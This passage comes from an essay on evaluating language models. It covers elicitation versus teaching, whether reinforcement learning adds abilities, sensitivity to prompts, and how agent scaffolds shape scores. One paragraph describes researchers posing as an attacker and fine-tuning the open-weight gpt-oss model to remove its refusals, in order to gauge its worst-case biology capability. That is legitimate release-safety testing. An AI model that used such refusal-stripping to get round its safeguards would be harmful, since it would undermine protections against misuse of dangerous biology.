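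In practice p₀ is almost never exactly zero, because language models give some tiny probability to almost any text. Li and Liu therefore use the budget to draw the line, and accept that it depends on the sampling method and the computation allowed. I still think "elicitable with 100 examples" is a meaningful property of weights, as long as the claim includes the number of examples.

Counting examples is a crude limit, though. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on a standard test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting information instead. Before the model trains on each example, they record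 how surprised it is by the correct label, in bits. From each figure they subtract the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and they add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples and its surprise per example falls from 2 bits to 0.5. The measure adds up the surprise above that final level across all the examples. If the fall comes right after the tenth example, the total is about 15 bits. If the fall is steady over all 1,000, the total is about 750. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has absorbed fifty times as much from the data, which looks much more like teaching. The measure has no natural cut-off for what counts as teaching, and its value depends on the training algorithm. A model can also absorb bits by learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring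 only the answer itself.

Their framework includes a useful control on the data, since random labels give an expected total of zero however long the training lasts. A control on the weights is also possible. It would give the same fine-tuning to a model that should lack the ability and test whether it catches up. But a network with random weights can't read English, so its failure at virology would not show that it lacked virology knowledge in particular. The control should resemble the examinee in everything except exposure to the subject, and such pairs are rare. Wallace and colleagues had a rough one. Their gpt-oss model was pre-trained on about half as much biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, yet after the same training against refusals the two did about equally well on biology. Half as much may have been enough, or other differences between the models may have made up for the gap.

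If the claim only compares two sets of weights, the evaluator can train both on the task and see what difference remains. Wang and Heckel did this with reinforcement learning, first on one labelled problem and then on the test questions, using the model's own majority answer in place of the correct one. In the published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After every model had the extra training, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the published gain was familiarity with the task. One version kept its lead. It had been distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's written solutions.

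For a decision about releasing weights, it makes more sense to base the limit on what a particular actor could do. Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and had a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The last condition answers the objection, because someone who could build the ability from scratch would gain little from downloading the weights. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools, biology data and a web browser. The resulting model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one of their main biology tests and below it on the rest, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold.

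This supports a claim about what that attacker could do with gpt-oss in 2025. Computation gets cheaper and training methods spread, so the claim will become outdated even though the weights never change. The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same malicious training. They note that this understates what the other models could be made to do.

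### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, people have argued about the line between eliciting and teaching in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises scores, but people disagree about whether it gives the weights new abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

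Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, pass@5 is about 0.78.

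A model can trail another at k = 1 and lead at large k. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it might solve 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 never. The trained model then leads by 54% to 5% at k = 1, but the base model leads by 64% to 60% at k = 20 and by 99% to 60% at k = 100.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions:

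| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They conclude that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. To check whether the base model had been guessing, since 256 tries give it many chances to hit the right number, they read the working behind its correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. Unlike the models trained this way, a distilled model beat its base at every k they plotted. Wang and Heckel reached a similar conclusion by a very different method, although both groups relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models.

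There is less support for the claim that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve than for the claim that it barely widens it. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six different algorithms, giving each model 256 attempts per problem (k = 256). Three of the six slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on the easier MATH500.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, argue that reinforcement learning does create abilities. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts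 before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that in standard training, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because there is no success to reward. But in the algebra experiment, the model learned to solve hard problems after being rewarded on easy ones.

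But some of the "new" abilities on hard problems would presumably have shown up in the old weights with more attempts. At a success rate of 0.0024, a model has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Most of the starting models had also already been through instruction training, so they were not base models in Yue and colleagues' sense.

The two groups disagree more about how many attempts should count than about what happens in training, and the right number of attempts depends on the claim. Someone attacking software can often run a thousand attempts and let a program pick the one that works, so the base model already has the ability they need and reinforcement learning mostly saves money. Someone following a laboratory protocol can't try 256 versions, so going from 10% to 28% on the first attempt is most of what matters to them. There is little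 evidence about what longer training does. Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether scaling up the training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

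## The prompted model as the examinee

A prompted model, such as GPT-4 in Kardanova and colleagues' pedagogy test, answers without tools. The examinee includes the model, system prompt, decoding settings, question format and any worked examples. Changing the prompt therefore changes the examinee, so a score from a single prompt describes only that combination of model and prompt.

Those pairs can differ a great deal. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, varying the order of the options, the layout of the prompt and the method of reading off an answer. All 26 resemble setups that evaluators use. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another. Four of the 12 models came first at least once, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places. The other two came first once each, by one question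 and by three.

People rarely want to know how a model does with only one prompt. Someone who says that a model knows medicine means that it will answer medical questions well however a reasonable person phrases them. To test that claim, the evaluator has to specify a population of prompts, such as the ways nurses type questions on a ward, and test a sample from it.

### Mean, spread, worst case and best case

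Suppose an evaluator has I prompts and J questions. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question j correctly under prompt i, and 0 otherwise. The score under prompt i is

Sᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The evaluator can then report the mean of these scores, the lowest, the highest, and the spread between the two. Here are two invented models, with scores in per cent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70 | 80 |
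| Prompt 2 | 71 | 74 |
| Prompt 3 | 72 | 66 |
| Prompt 4 | 69 | 58 |
| Prompt 5 | 68 | 52 |
| Mean | 70 | 66 |
| Best case | 72 | 80 |
| Worst case | 68 | 52 |
| Spread | 4 | 28 |

Model A has the higher average score across prompts, but model B scores higher with its best prompt. A is the better choice for a public chatbot, which has to handle whatever people type. B is better for a company that will use one fixed prompt, provided it chooses that prompt on different questions from the ones it reports. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues similarly recommend using the average over many prompts to judge robustness, and each model's score with its best prompt when building a product.

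Even the mean depends on how users' prompts are distributed. If 40% of users write something like prompt 1, 40% write something like prompt 2, and the rest are split evenly among the other three, B's mean rises to 73.3% and A's is 70.3%.

The best and worst cases also depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries, since an extra prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it. Quantiles are less sensitive to the number of prompts. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user unskilled at prompting might get.

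"Worst case" can also mean either the score under the worst setup or the share of questions answered correctly under every setup. Parupudi found that gemma4-31b got 31% of the questions right under its worst setup, but only 4% right under all 26. The worst-setup score matters to someone stuck with a bad prompt, and the all-setups share to someone who needs each answer to hold however they ask. The corresponding best case, the share answered correctly under at least one setup, was 98%. That is much too generous as a measure of knowledge, because with six random orders of four options, a model that always chose the first option would be right at least once on about 82% of questions.

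### Filling in a large grid from a sample

Testing every prompt on every question takes a lot of computation. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 prompts would require 1.4 million answers per model. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, a method that estimates the results for every combination of prompt and question from a small part of them.

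The evaluator first picks cells of the grid at random, but evenly, so that each prompt gets about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of prompts. The next step is to fit a formula to the answers:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

This is the Rasch model again, except that θᵢ now describes the language model under prompt i, so each prompt acts as a separate examinee. For each prompt, the evaluator keeps the answers already collected, fills the empty cells with the predicted probabilities, and averages the row. Sorting these averages gives the quantiles across prompts.

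For example, suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts and 1,000 questions and collects 2,000 answers, as many as in two ordinary test runs, using 20 questions per prompt. Under one prompt, the model answers 10 of the 20 correctly, for a raw score of 50%. If it also did badly on those 20 questions under other prompts, the formula attributes much of the failure to hard questions and might predict a score of 62% on the other 980. The estimated score for that prompt is then (10 + 0.62 × 980)/1,000, or about 62%.

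Nearly all of that estimate comes from the formula, so its accuracy depends on how well the formula fits. The simplest version assumes that a good prompt helps by the same amount on every question, on the scale of θ. A prompt that helps with algebra and hurts with history violates this assumption. Polo and colleagues improve the estimates by describing each prompt, for instance by its line breaks and colons, so that results from one prompt inform the estimates for similar prompts. On MMLU, they could accurately estimate quantiles over 100 prompts with the evaluation budget of two ordinary runs. Extreme quantiles, which are the relevant ones for worst-case performance, were harder to estimate than the median.

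Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompts. Averaged over all subjects, the prompt made fairly little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, the spread in scores across prompts averaged around 10 percentage points for most models. Prompts that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so there was no obviously fair prompt for all of them. The method also needs a pool of prompts, and they leave open how to choose it.

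### Early results and newer models

Much of the worry about prompts began with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Over 53 tasks, the median spread in scores was 17 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 88 and 56. The two models are hard to compare because LLaMA was scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers and GPT-3.5 by matching its text. Mizrahi and colleagues then tested reworded prompts on 20 models and 39 tasks. According to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the rewordings changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

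Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring caused much of this variation between prompts. They tested seven models under 12 prompts and scored the answers both with the usual automatic methods and with a language model that compared each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt when option probabilities were compared, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

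A judge isn't always necessary, since Hua and colleagues found that a careful program that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable on mathematics problems. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), an analysis of 140,000 responses, traces much of the difference between formats to whether a program could find an answer in the output. In Parupudi's experiment, the share of questions that models got right every time averaged 60% when he varied the option order, but only 31% when he varied how he read off the answer. Comparing probabilities revealed hidden knowledge in the small base models that Hu and Frank tested, but it can apparently understate what a model trained to write answers knows.

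Better scoring doesn't entirely remove the problem. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. The model was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of the questions. An average can stay steady while many individual answers change. A model used as a judge is also a prompted model. When Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts for grading open-ended responses, the ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of the prompts. The task was easier for Hua and colleagues' judge because it was given the correct answer.

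*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on questions with typos, merged words, stray punctuation and rewordings. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to words or spelling lowered Claude's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful rewording lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. In a separate test, however, written reasoning only reduced Claude's loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

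Romanou and colleagues also report what share of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. It was more than 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. They split the variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second, V_prompt, from the model getting the same question right under one prompt and wrong under another. V_prompt's share of the total can be large even when the overall score is the same under every prompt. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other 10 right under half of the prompts. It could score 95% under every prompt, yet V_prompt would be 0.025 out of a total of 0.0475, or 53%. If the model instead always failed 30 of those 90 questions, the share would drop to 11%, even though the same 10 questions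 still depended on the prompt. A high share may therefore reflect only that the test has become easy. The prompt shares are also upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from random variation between runs.

### Two studies with opposite results

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, measured how patient models are with money. They asked each model whether a user should take $100 now or a larger sum later, varied the later sum, and worked out the annual interest rate that best fitted the model's choices. They repeated this on six models with 36 prompts. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rate, while the prompt explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant.

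Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about tests of social bias. They gave 13 models questions about social groups in 22 formats. The format explained a median of 55% to 90% of the variance, depending on which of the four scores was used. For some models, including GLM 4.7 Flash, a few scores changed sign, so the model seemed biased in opposite directions under different formats.

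The studies conflict much less than these figures suggest, partly because they changed different things. The 36 prompts in EconEvals differ only in a sentence that gives the user's name. That is a good test of whether a name affects the advice, but very weak evidence about the effect of rewording the question. Tang and colleagues changed how the answer options appeared, or left them out, and changed whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. This order may affect how the model reaches its answer, because a model that writes its reasons first can use them to choose.

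The percentages also have different denominators. Fish and colleagues included differences between models in the total variance. Tang and colleagues looked at one model and one category of question at a time, so the only variance besides that from the format was random variation between five repeated runs. Both headline results could therefore come from the same data. Suppose the variance is 98 between models, 1.8 between prompts and 0.2 between repeated runs. The choice of model then explains 98% of the total, but within any one model the prompt explains 1.8 out of 2.0, or 90%.

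The 97.9% depends on which models are in the comparison, too. In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an implied interest rate of 11.3%, while the other five models were between 3.8% and 6.8%. Without that outlier, the model's share would probably be smaller, even though no model had become more sensitive to prompts. (With 22 formats and five runs of each, chance alone would produce a share of about 19% in the fairness study, but the medians are far above that.)

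The scores also behave differently. Each interest rate summarises hundreds of choices, and Fish and colleagues swapped the two options half the time, which cancels any preference for the first one. A bias score is a balance between two directions, and many were close to zero, where a small shift can change the sign. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash's score went from +0.122 to −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. In every reversal reported for that model, one of the two scores was within 0.005 of zero. This looks more like a bias that disappears under some formats than one that reverses.

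For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest and weakest scores on the same benchmark never had opposite signs, but they did differ in size. Claude's bias score for age, on questions that don't contain enough information to answer, ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. It is fair to claim that Claude's age bias had the same direction across these 22 formats, but not to report either number as its score for all of them.

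The subject of a question may also affect how stable a model's answers are. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often a model gave its most common answer across variants of a question. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. When only the order of the options changed, the figures fell to 0.485 and 0.328. Opinion questions may be less stable because they have no correct answer. A preference for money now or later has none either, yet it was stable when only the user's name changed. Testing the interest-rate questions with Tang and colleagues' formats would show how much of that stability is due to the mildness of the prompt changes.

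### Is odd wording noise or part of the ability?

If the claim is that a model knows chemistry, typos in the questions are an auxiliary demand, and the evaluator should correct them. If the claim is that a chatbot can help customers who type on their phones, coping with typos is part of the ability, and a test without them will overstate it. Romanou and colleagues' typos are a good test of the second claim. Their extra quotation marks around a question are less relevant to it, because few customers would type them, although a badly written program might add them.

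The same reasoning determines which parts of the prompt to vary. A tutoring company fixes its system prompt while its students phrase questions in their own ways, so an evaluator of the tutor should keep the system prompt constant and sample the students' phrasings. If the claim is about how well the underlying model will serve developers in general, the evaluator should vary the system prompt as well.

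Averaging over prompts works poorly when the answers depend mainly on the prompt. Suppose a model agrees with a political statement whenever "agree" is the first option and disagrees whenever "disagree" is. The average is neutral, but the answers reflect a preference for first options rather than a political view. Kamal and colleagues make the related point that changes across prompts are partly evidence of how fragile the stance is.

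Accuracy can hide such patterns in factual tests too. *POSIX* (2024) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question from one that gives a different wrong answer to each. The first model may have a definite misconception, while the second is probably guessing.

Some question formats test different skills, so their scores should not be averaged together. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text. Recognising a painter's name in a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models, so anyone making a claim about knowledge of art history should specify whether they mean recognition or recall.

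*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks evaluators to publish the exact template, the decoding settings, the item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the results. It also warns that rerunning one template tests only whether the result repeats. Readers should also know where the prompts came from, because evaluators often have a language model write the variants, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may make questions easier by standardising the language. Even a large set of these variants could be a poor sample of what customers type.

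## The agent with tools as the examinee

Unlike a prompted model, an agent can act, look at the result and act again, so its score depends on both the model and the scaffold that carries out its actions.

### What a scaffold does in one task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, takes to carry out a user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

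1. The scaffold receives the request and builds a prompt around it, with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, rules about file access and the name of the current folder.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool. Here the model asks to run a command that prints the README.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the request and its output to the prompt.
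4. It sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may now ask to edit the file, and the cycle repeats.
5. If the conversation grows past a set number of tokens, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin calls this compaction.
6. When the model replies with a message and no tool request, the scaffold stops and returns control to the user.

The model only produces text, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it in the prompt. How well the scaffold manages that prompt can greatly affect the score. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted the conversation, the model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

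Codex follows a pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Other designs divide the work into roles, often played by the same model with different instructions. In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the planner writes a complete plan without using tools, then the executor receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out and submits an answer, and the rater accepts the answer or gives a reason for rejecting it. After a rejection, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again.

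### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared these three designs in a pre-registered study, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were on record before the data came in. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 of them, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2, and gave each of five models three attempts per question with each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. These are the percentages of finished Level 2 runs that produced the right answer:

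| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Each scaffold puts a different model first. The largest gap within one model is Opus's, which Starace puts at 28 points, from 56% to 84%. (That figure leaves out only the runs that hit one particular software fault, so it differs slightly from the table.)

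Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1 this held for the Claude models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on the scaffold at least as much as Haiku, the weakest.

Every model in the study ran with reasoning off, although the plan had been to leave it on, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before each action.

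All 348 unfinished runs also belonged to Claude models. Most hit the fault, which arose when a model tried to fetch a web page and Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software did not recognise. For Opus at Level 2, the fault ended 96 runs with the two planning scaffolds and none with ReAct. If unfinished runs count as wrong, Opus's gap shrinks from 28 points to 14, and GPT-5.5 overtakes Opus under planner-actor-rater. Counting them as wrong is too harsh on Opus, but leaving them out assumes they would have scored like the finished ones, and runs that fetch many web pages may well be harder than average.

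The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had the same search tool and text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, Opus's scores differ by only 2.5 points and Sonnet's by 2.9, while Haiku's differ by 27.5. These differences fit the original prediction much better, although Gemini's 10.8-point difference does not. The difference in tools matters for claims about the effect of planning, but not for claims about the whole agent.

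Results on SWE-bench also suggest that stronger models depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range probably narrowed partly because the benchmark left less room for the later models' scores to differ.

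### When the scaffold supplies the ability

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that, under a common assumption, a scaffold can do more than organise abilities the model already has.

Their example is finding out whether a route exists between two junctions in a town of one-way streets. The model only has to answer questions such as "does a street lead directly from A to B?", which it can do by looking up one entry in a table. The scaffold does the search by keeping a list of the junctions it has reached. It uses the model's answers to find which others each one leads to, adds those to the list, and continues until it reaches the destination or runs out of junctions. For N junctions, this takes at most N² questions.

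To answer the whole question alone, the model would have to search internally. A transformer, the type of network these models use, has a fixed number of layers, so for each token it can do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Theorists place such computations in a class called TC⁰. The route problem is one of the hardest in another class, NL, the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Gai and colleagues assume that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, which is widely believed but unproved. If that assumption holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable (polynomial) size can solve the route problem on every map.

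Nor does it help if the model writes brief notes first. Suppose the description of the map is n symbols long and the notes are c·log₂ n symbols, drawn from an alphabet of k. The number of possible notes is then

k^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ k)

With k = 2, c = 2 and n = 1,000, there are about a million possible sets of notes. Because this number grows only polynomially with n, a TC⁰ circuit can check every set at once, so the notes add no ability beyond what such a circuit already has.

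The proof does not cover long notes, but current reasoning models write thousands of tokens. In one of Gai and colleagues' experiments, small models learned to solve 20-step arithmetic problems while writing out different numbers of steps. Those that wrote at least 19 steps matched the scaffold, while those that wrote far fewer did much worse. So the theorem supports only the conclusion that a scaffold can add an ability that a given model lacks when the model has limited room to reason.

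Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could give a model the scaffold's benefit without the scaffold. On competition mathematics, the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of problems without a scaffold. A scaffold that called it 85 times, combining groups of attempts into new solutions, reached 43.6%. Copies of the model trained on records of the scaffold's successful runs levelled off at about 36%. They gained most of the benefit of scaffolds that made only a few calls, but not the further improvement from combining many attempts.

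A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap, though it was presumably better at mathematics to begin with. Gai and colleagues' experiments on bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles avoid this problem because they trained those models from scratch. Students the same size as the original model performed worse than the scaffold regardless of the amount of training data, while larger ones eventually caught up.

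### A strong model writes the scaffold for a weak one

In the route example, the model does nothing that an ordinary database couldn't do. Some real agents come close to this. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each strong model saw 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

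In most runs the weak model was GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% across the four tests without a scaffold. The best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, raised the average to 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

The 91.2% is weak evidence that GPT-5.4-mini understands other minds. Builders could write ordinary code that answered questions without calling the model, and in the best run such code answered 86% of them. GPT-5.4-mini therefore contributed at most about 14 of the 91 points. This is approximate because the average gives the four tests equal weight. In a run with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, code answered every question and the score was 87.9%, so any other model in GPT-5.4-mini's place would have scored the same.

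The code worked best on BigToM, a test where the answer often depends on whether a character saw something change. A program can look for that in the text. Conversations between several people were harder to reduce to rules.

Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds helped most on tests where the weak model had the most room to improve, with a correlation of 0.75, and suggest instead that scaffolding mainly recovers "latent competence". But code that ignored the model would produce the same pattern. A program that scores 90% on every test would add 40 points where the model scored 50% and 10 points where it scored 80%.

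Swapping the weak model is more informative. Without a scaffold, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1%, 27 points above GPT-5.4-mini. When GPT-5.5 wrote scaffolds for both in the same coding environment, they averaged 90.1% and 85.5%, which narrowed the gap to 4.6 points. This suggests that the model that wrote the scaffolds mattered more than the model being tested, although GPT-5.5 wrote a separate scaffold for each, so the weak model was not the only thing that changed.

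Other runs are more informative about GPT-5.4-mini. In one, the score was 66.4%, 17.6 points above the starting level, even though code answered only 10% of the questions. Most of that gain must have come from better prompts and handling of answers, so it is reasonable to say that the score with the plain prompt understated the model's ability. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which averaged 65.6% in one coding environment and 70.6% in another. No stronger model helped, so these scores reflect GPT-5.4-mini's own abilities, but partly its ability to program rather than to understand stories.

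Qian and colleagues propose using such scores to evaluate the builder. That makes sense for the run in which code answered every question. The examinee is then Opus 4.7, and the claim is that it can study 195 examples and write a program that answers similar questions.

### What an agent score supports

An agent's score supports the claim that a specific version of a product completes about that share of similar tasks. The claim can be true whichever part of the agent produced the answers. A customer who needs answers to BigToM-style questions gets them from the all-code agent too. But similarity to the tested tasks matters more for that agent, because rules written for four tests may fail on a story with a different structure.

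The same score is weak evidence about how the model would do in another product. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. This table gives the percentage of problems solved by Qwen3-32B and three models that developers had fine-tuned from it for agent work:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
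| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

SWE-Lego and SERA perform almost equally well in OpenHands, but in OpenCode SERA solves four times as many problems, and SWE-Lego does worse than its base model. This happens because SWE-Lego writes its tool requests in a format that OpenCode can't parse, so in most runs OpenCode had nothing to execute. The result shows a real failure of SWE-Lego and OpenCode together, but it is weak evidence about whether SWE-Lego can fix bugs.

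Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation to fine-tuning, because the models' scores before fine-tuning differ less between scaffolds. This is true in percentage points, but the original Qwen3-32B scores 72% lower in its worst scaffold than in its best, a larger relative drop than SERA's or Nex-N1's. Fine-tuning clearly made SWE-Lego dependent on certain scaffolds, but the original model's scores also varied with the scaffold.

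### Models trained inside their own scaffolds

Developers increasingly train a model in the scaffold they will sell it with. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained by reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools. Training also taught the model to summarise its own work when a conversation grew too long, by rewarding summaries that led to good solutions. Part of a job that scaffolds often handle was thus trained into the weights. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI likewise writes that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

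Models often perform better in their developers' scaffolds. In *AgencyBench* (2026), which compared scaffolds on only ten scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when it moved from the benchmark's own scaffold to Anthropic's. *PostTrainBench* (2026) found that developers' command-line agents consistently beat OpenCode with the same model. Developers may have trained their models and scaffolds together, or they may simply have built better scaffolds. In *AgencyBench*, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which come from other developers, also improved in Anthropic's scaffold, by 10.6% and 8.6%, though their developers may have trained them for it.

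*CoTrace* (2026) offers more direct evidence, from an experiment that developed a model and scaffold together. In the minimal mini-swe-agent scaffold, the original model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite problems, and a version trained on example solutions solved only 24.7%. The trained version solved 35.0% in the scaffold developed for it. It finished without submitting a fix on 155 problems in the minimal scaffold, compared with 64 in its own. Someone who tested it only in the minimal scaffold would conclude that training had damaged the model. In its own scaffold, it scored just 0.3 percentage points higher than the original model had in the minimal one.

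How much an agent retains when its scaffold changes depends on how it was trained. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), developers could remove the written guidance after training and keep the gains from it, but the agent still needed its specially developed tools and automatic checks to perform fully. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) reports that when the scaffold displayed its rules throughout reinforcement learning, the knowledge stayed in the scaffold. It contrasts this with earlier work in which fine-tuning on a model's best runs moved the scaffold's benefit into the weights.

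Developers can also train one model in many scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in OpenCode, Pi, DeepSeek's own scaffold and several versions of Claude Code. Scores rose in all of them as training continued. Such variety may help a model work in unfamiliar scaffolds, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. Nex-N1 was also trained on examples in several formats, yet it solved only 15.6% of problems in mini-swe-agent.

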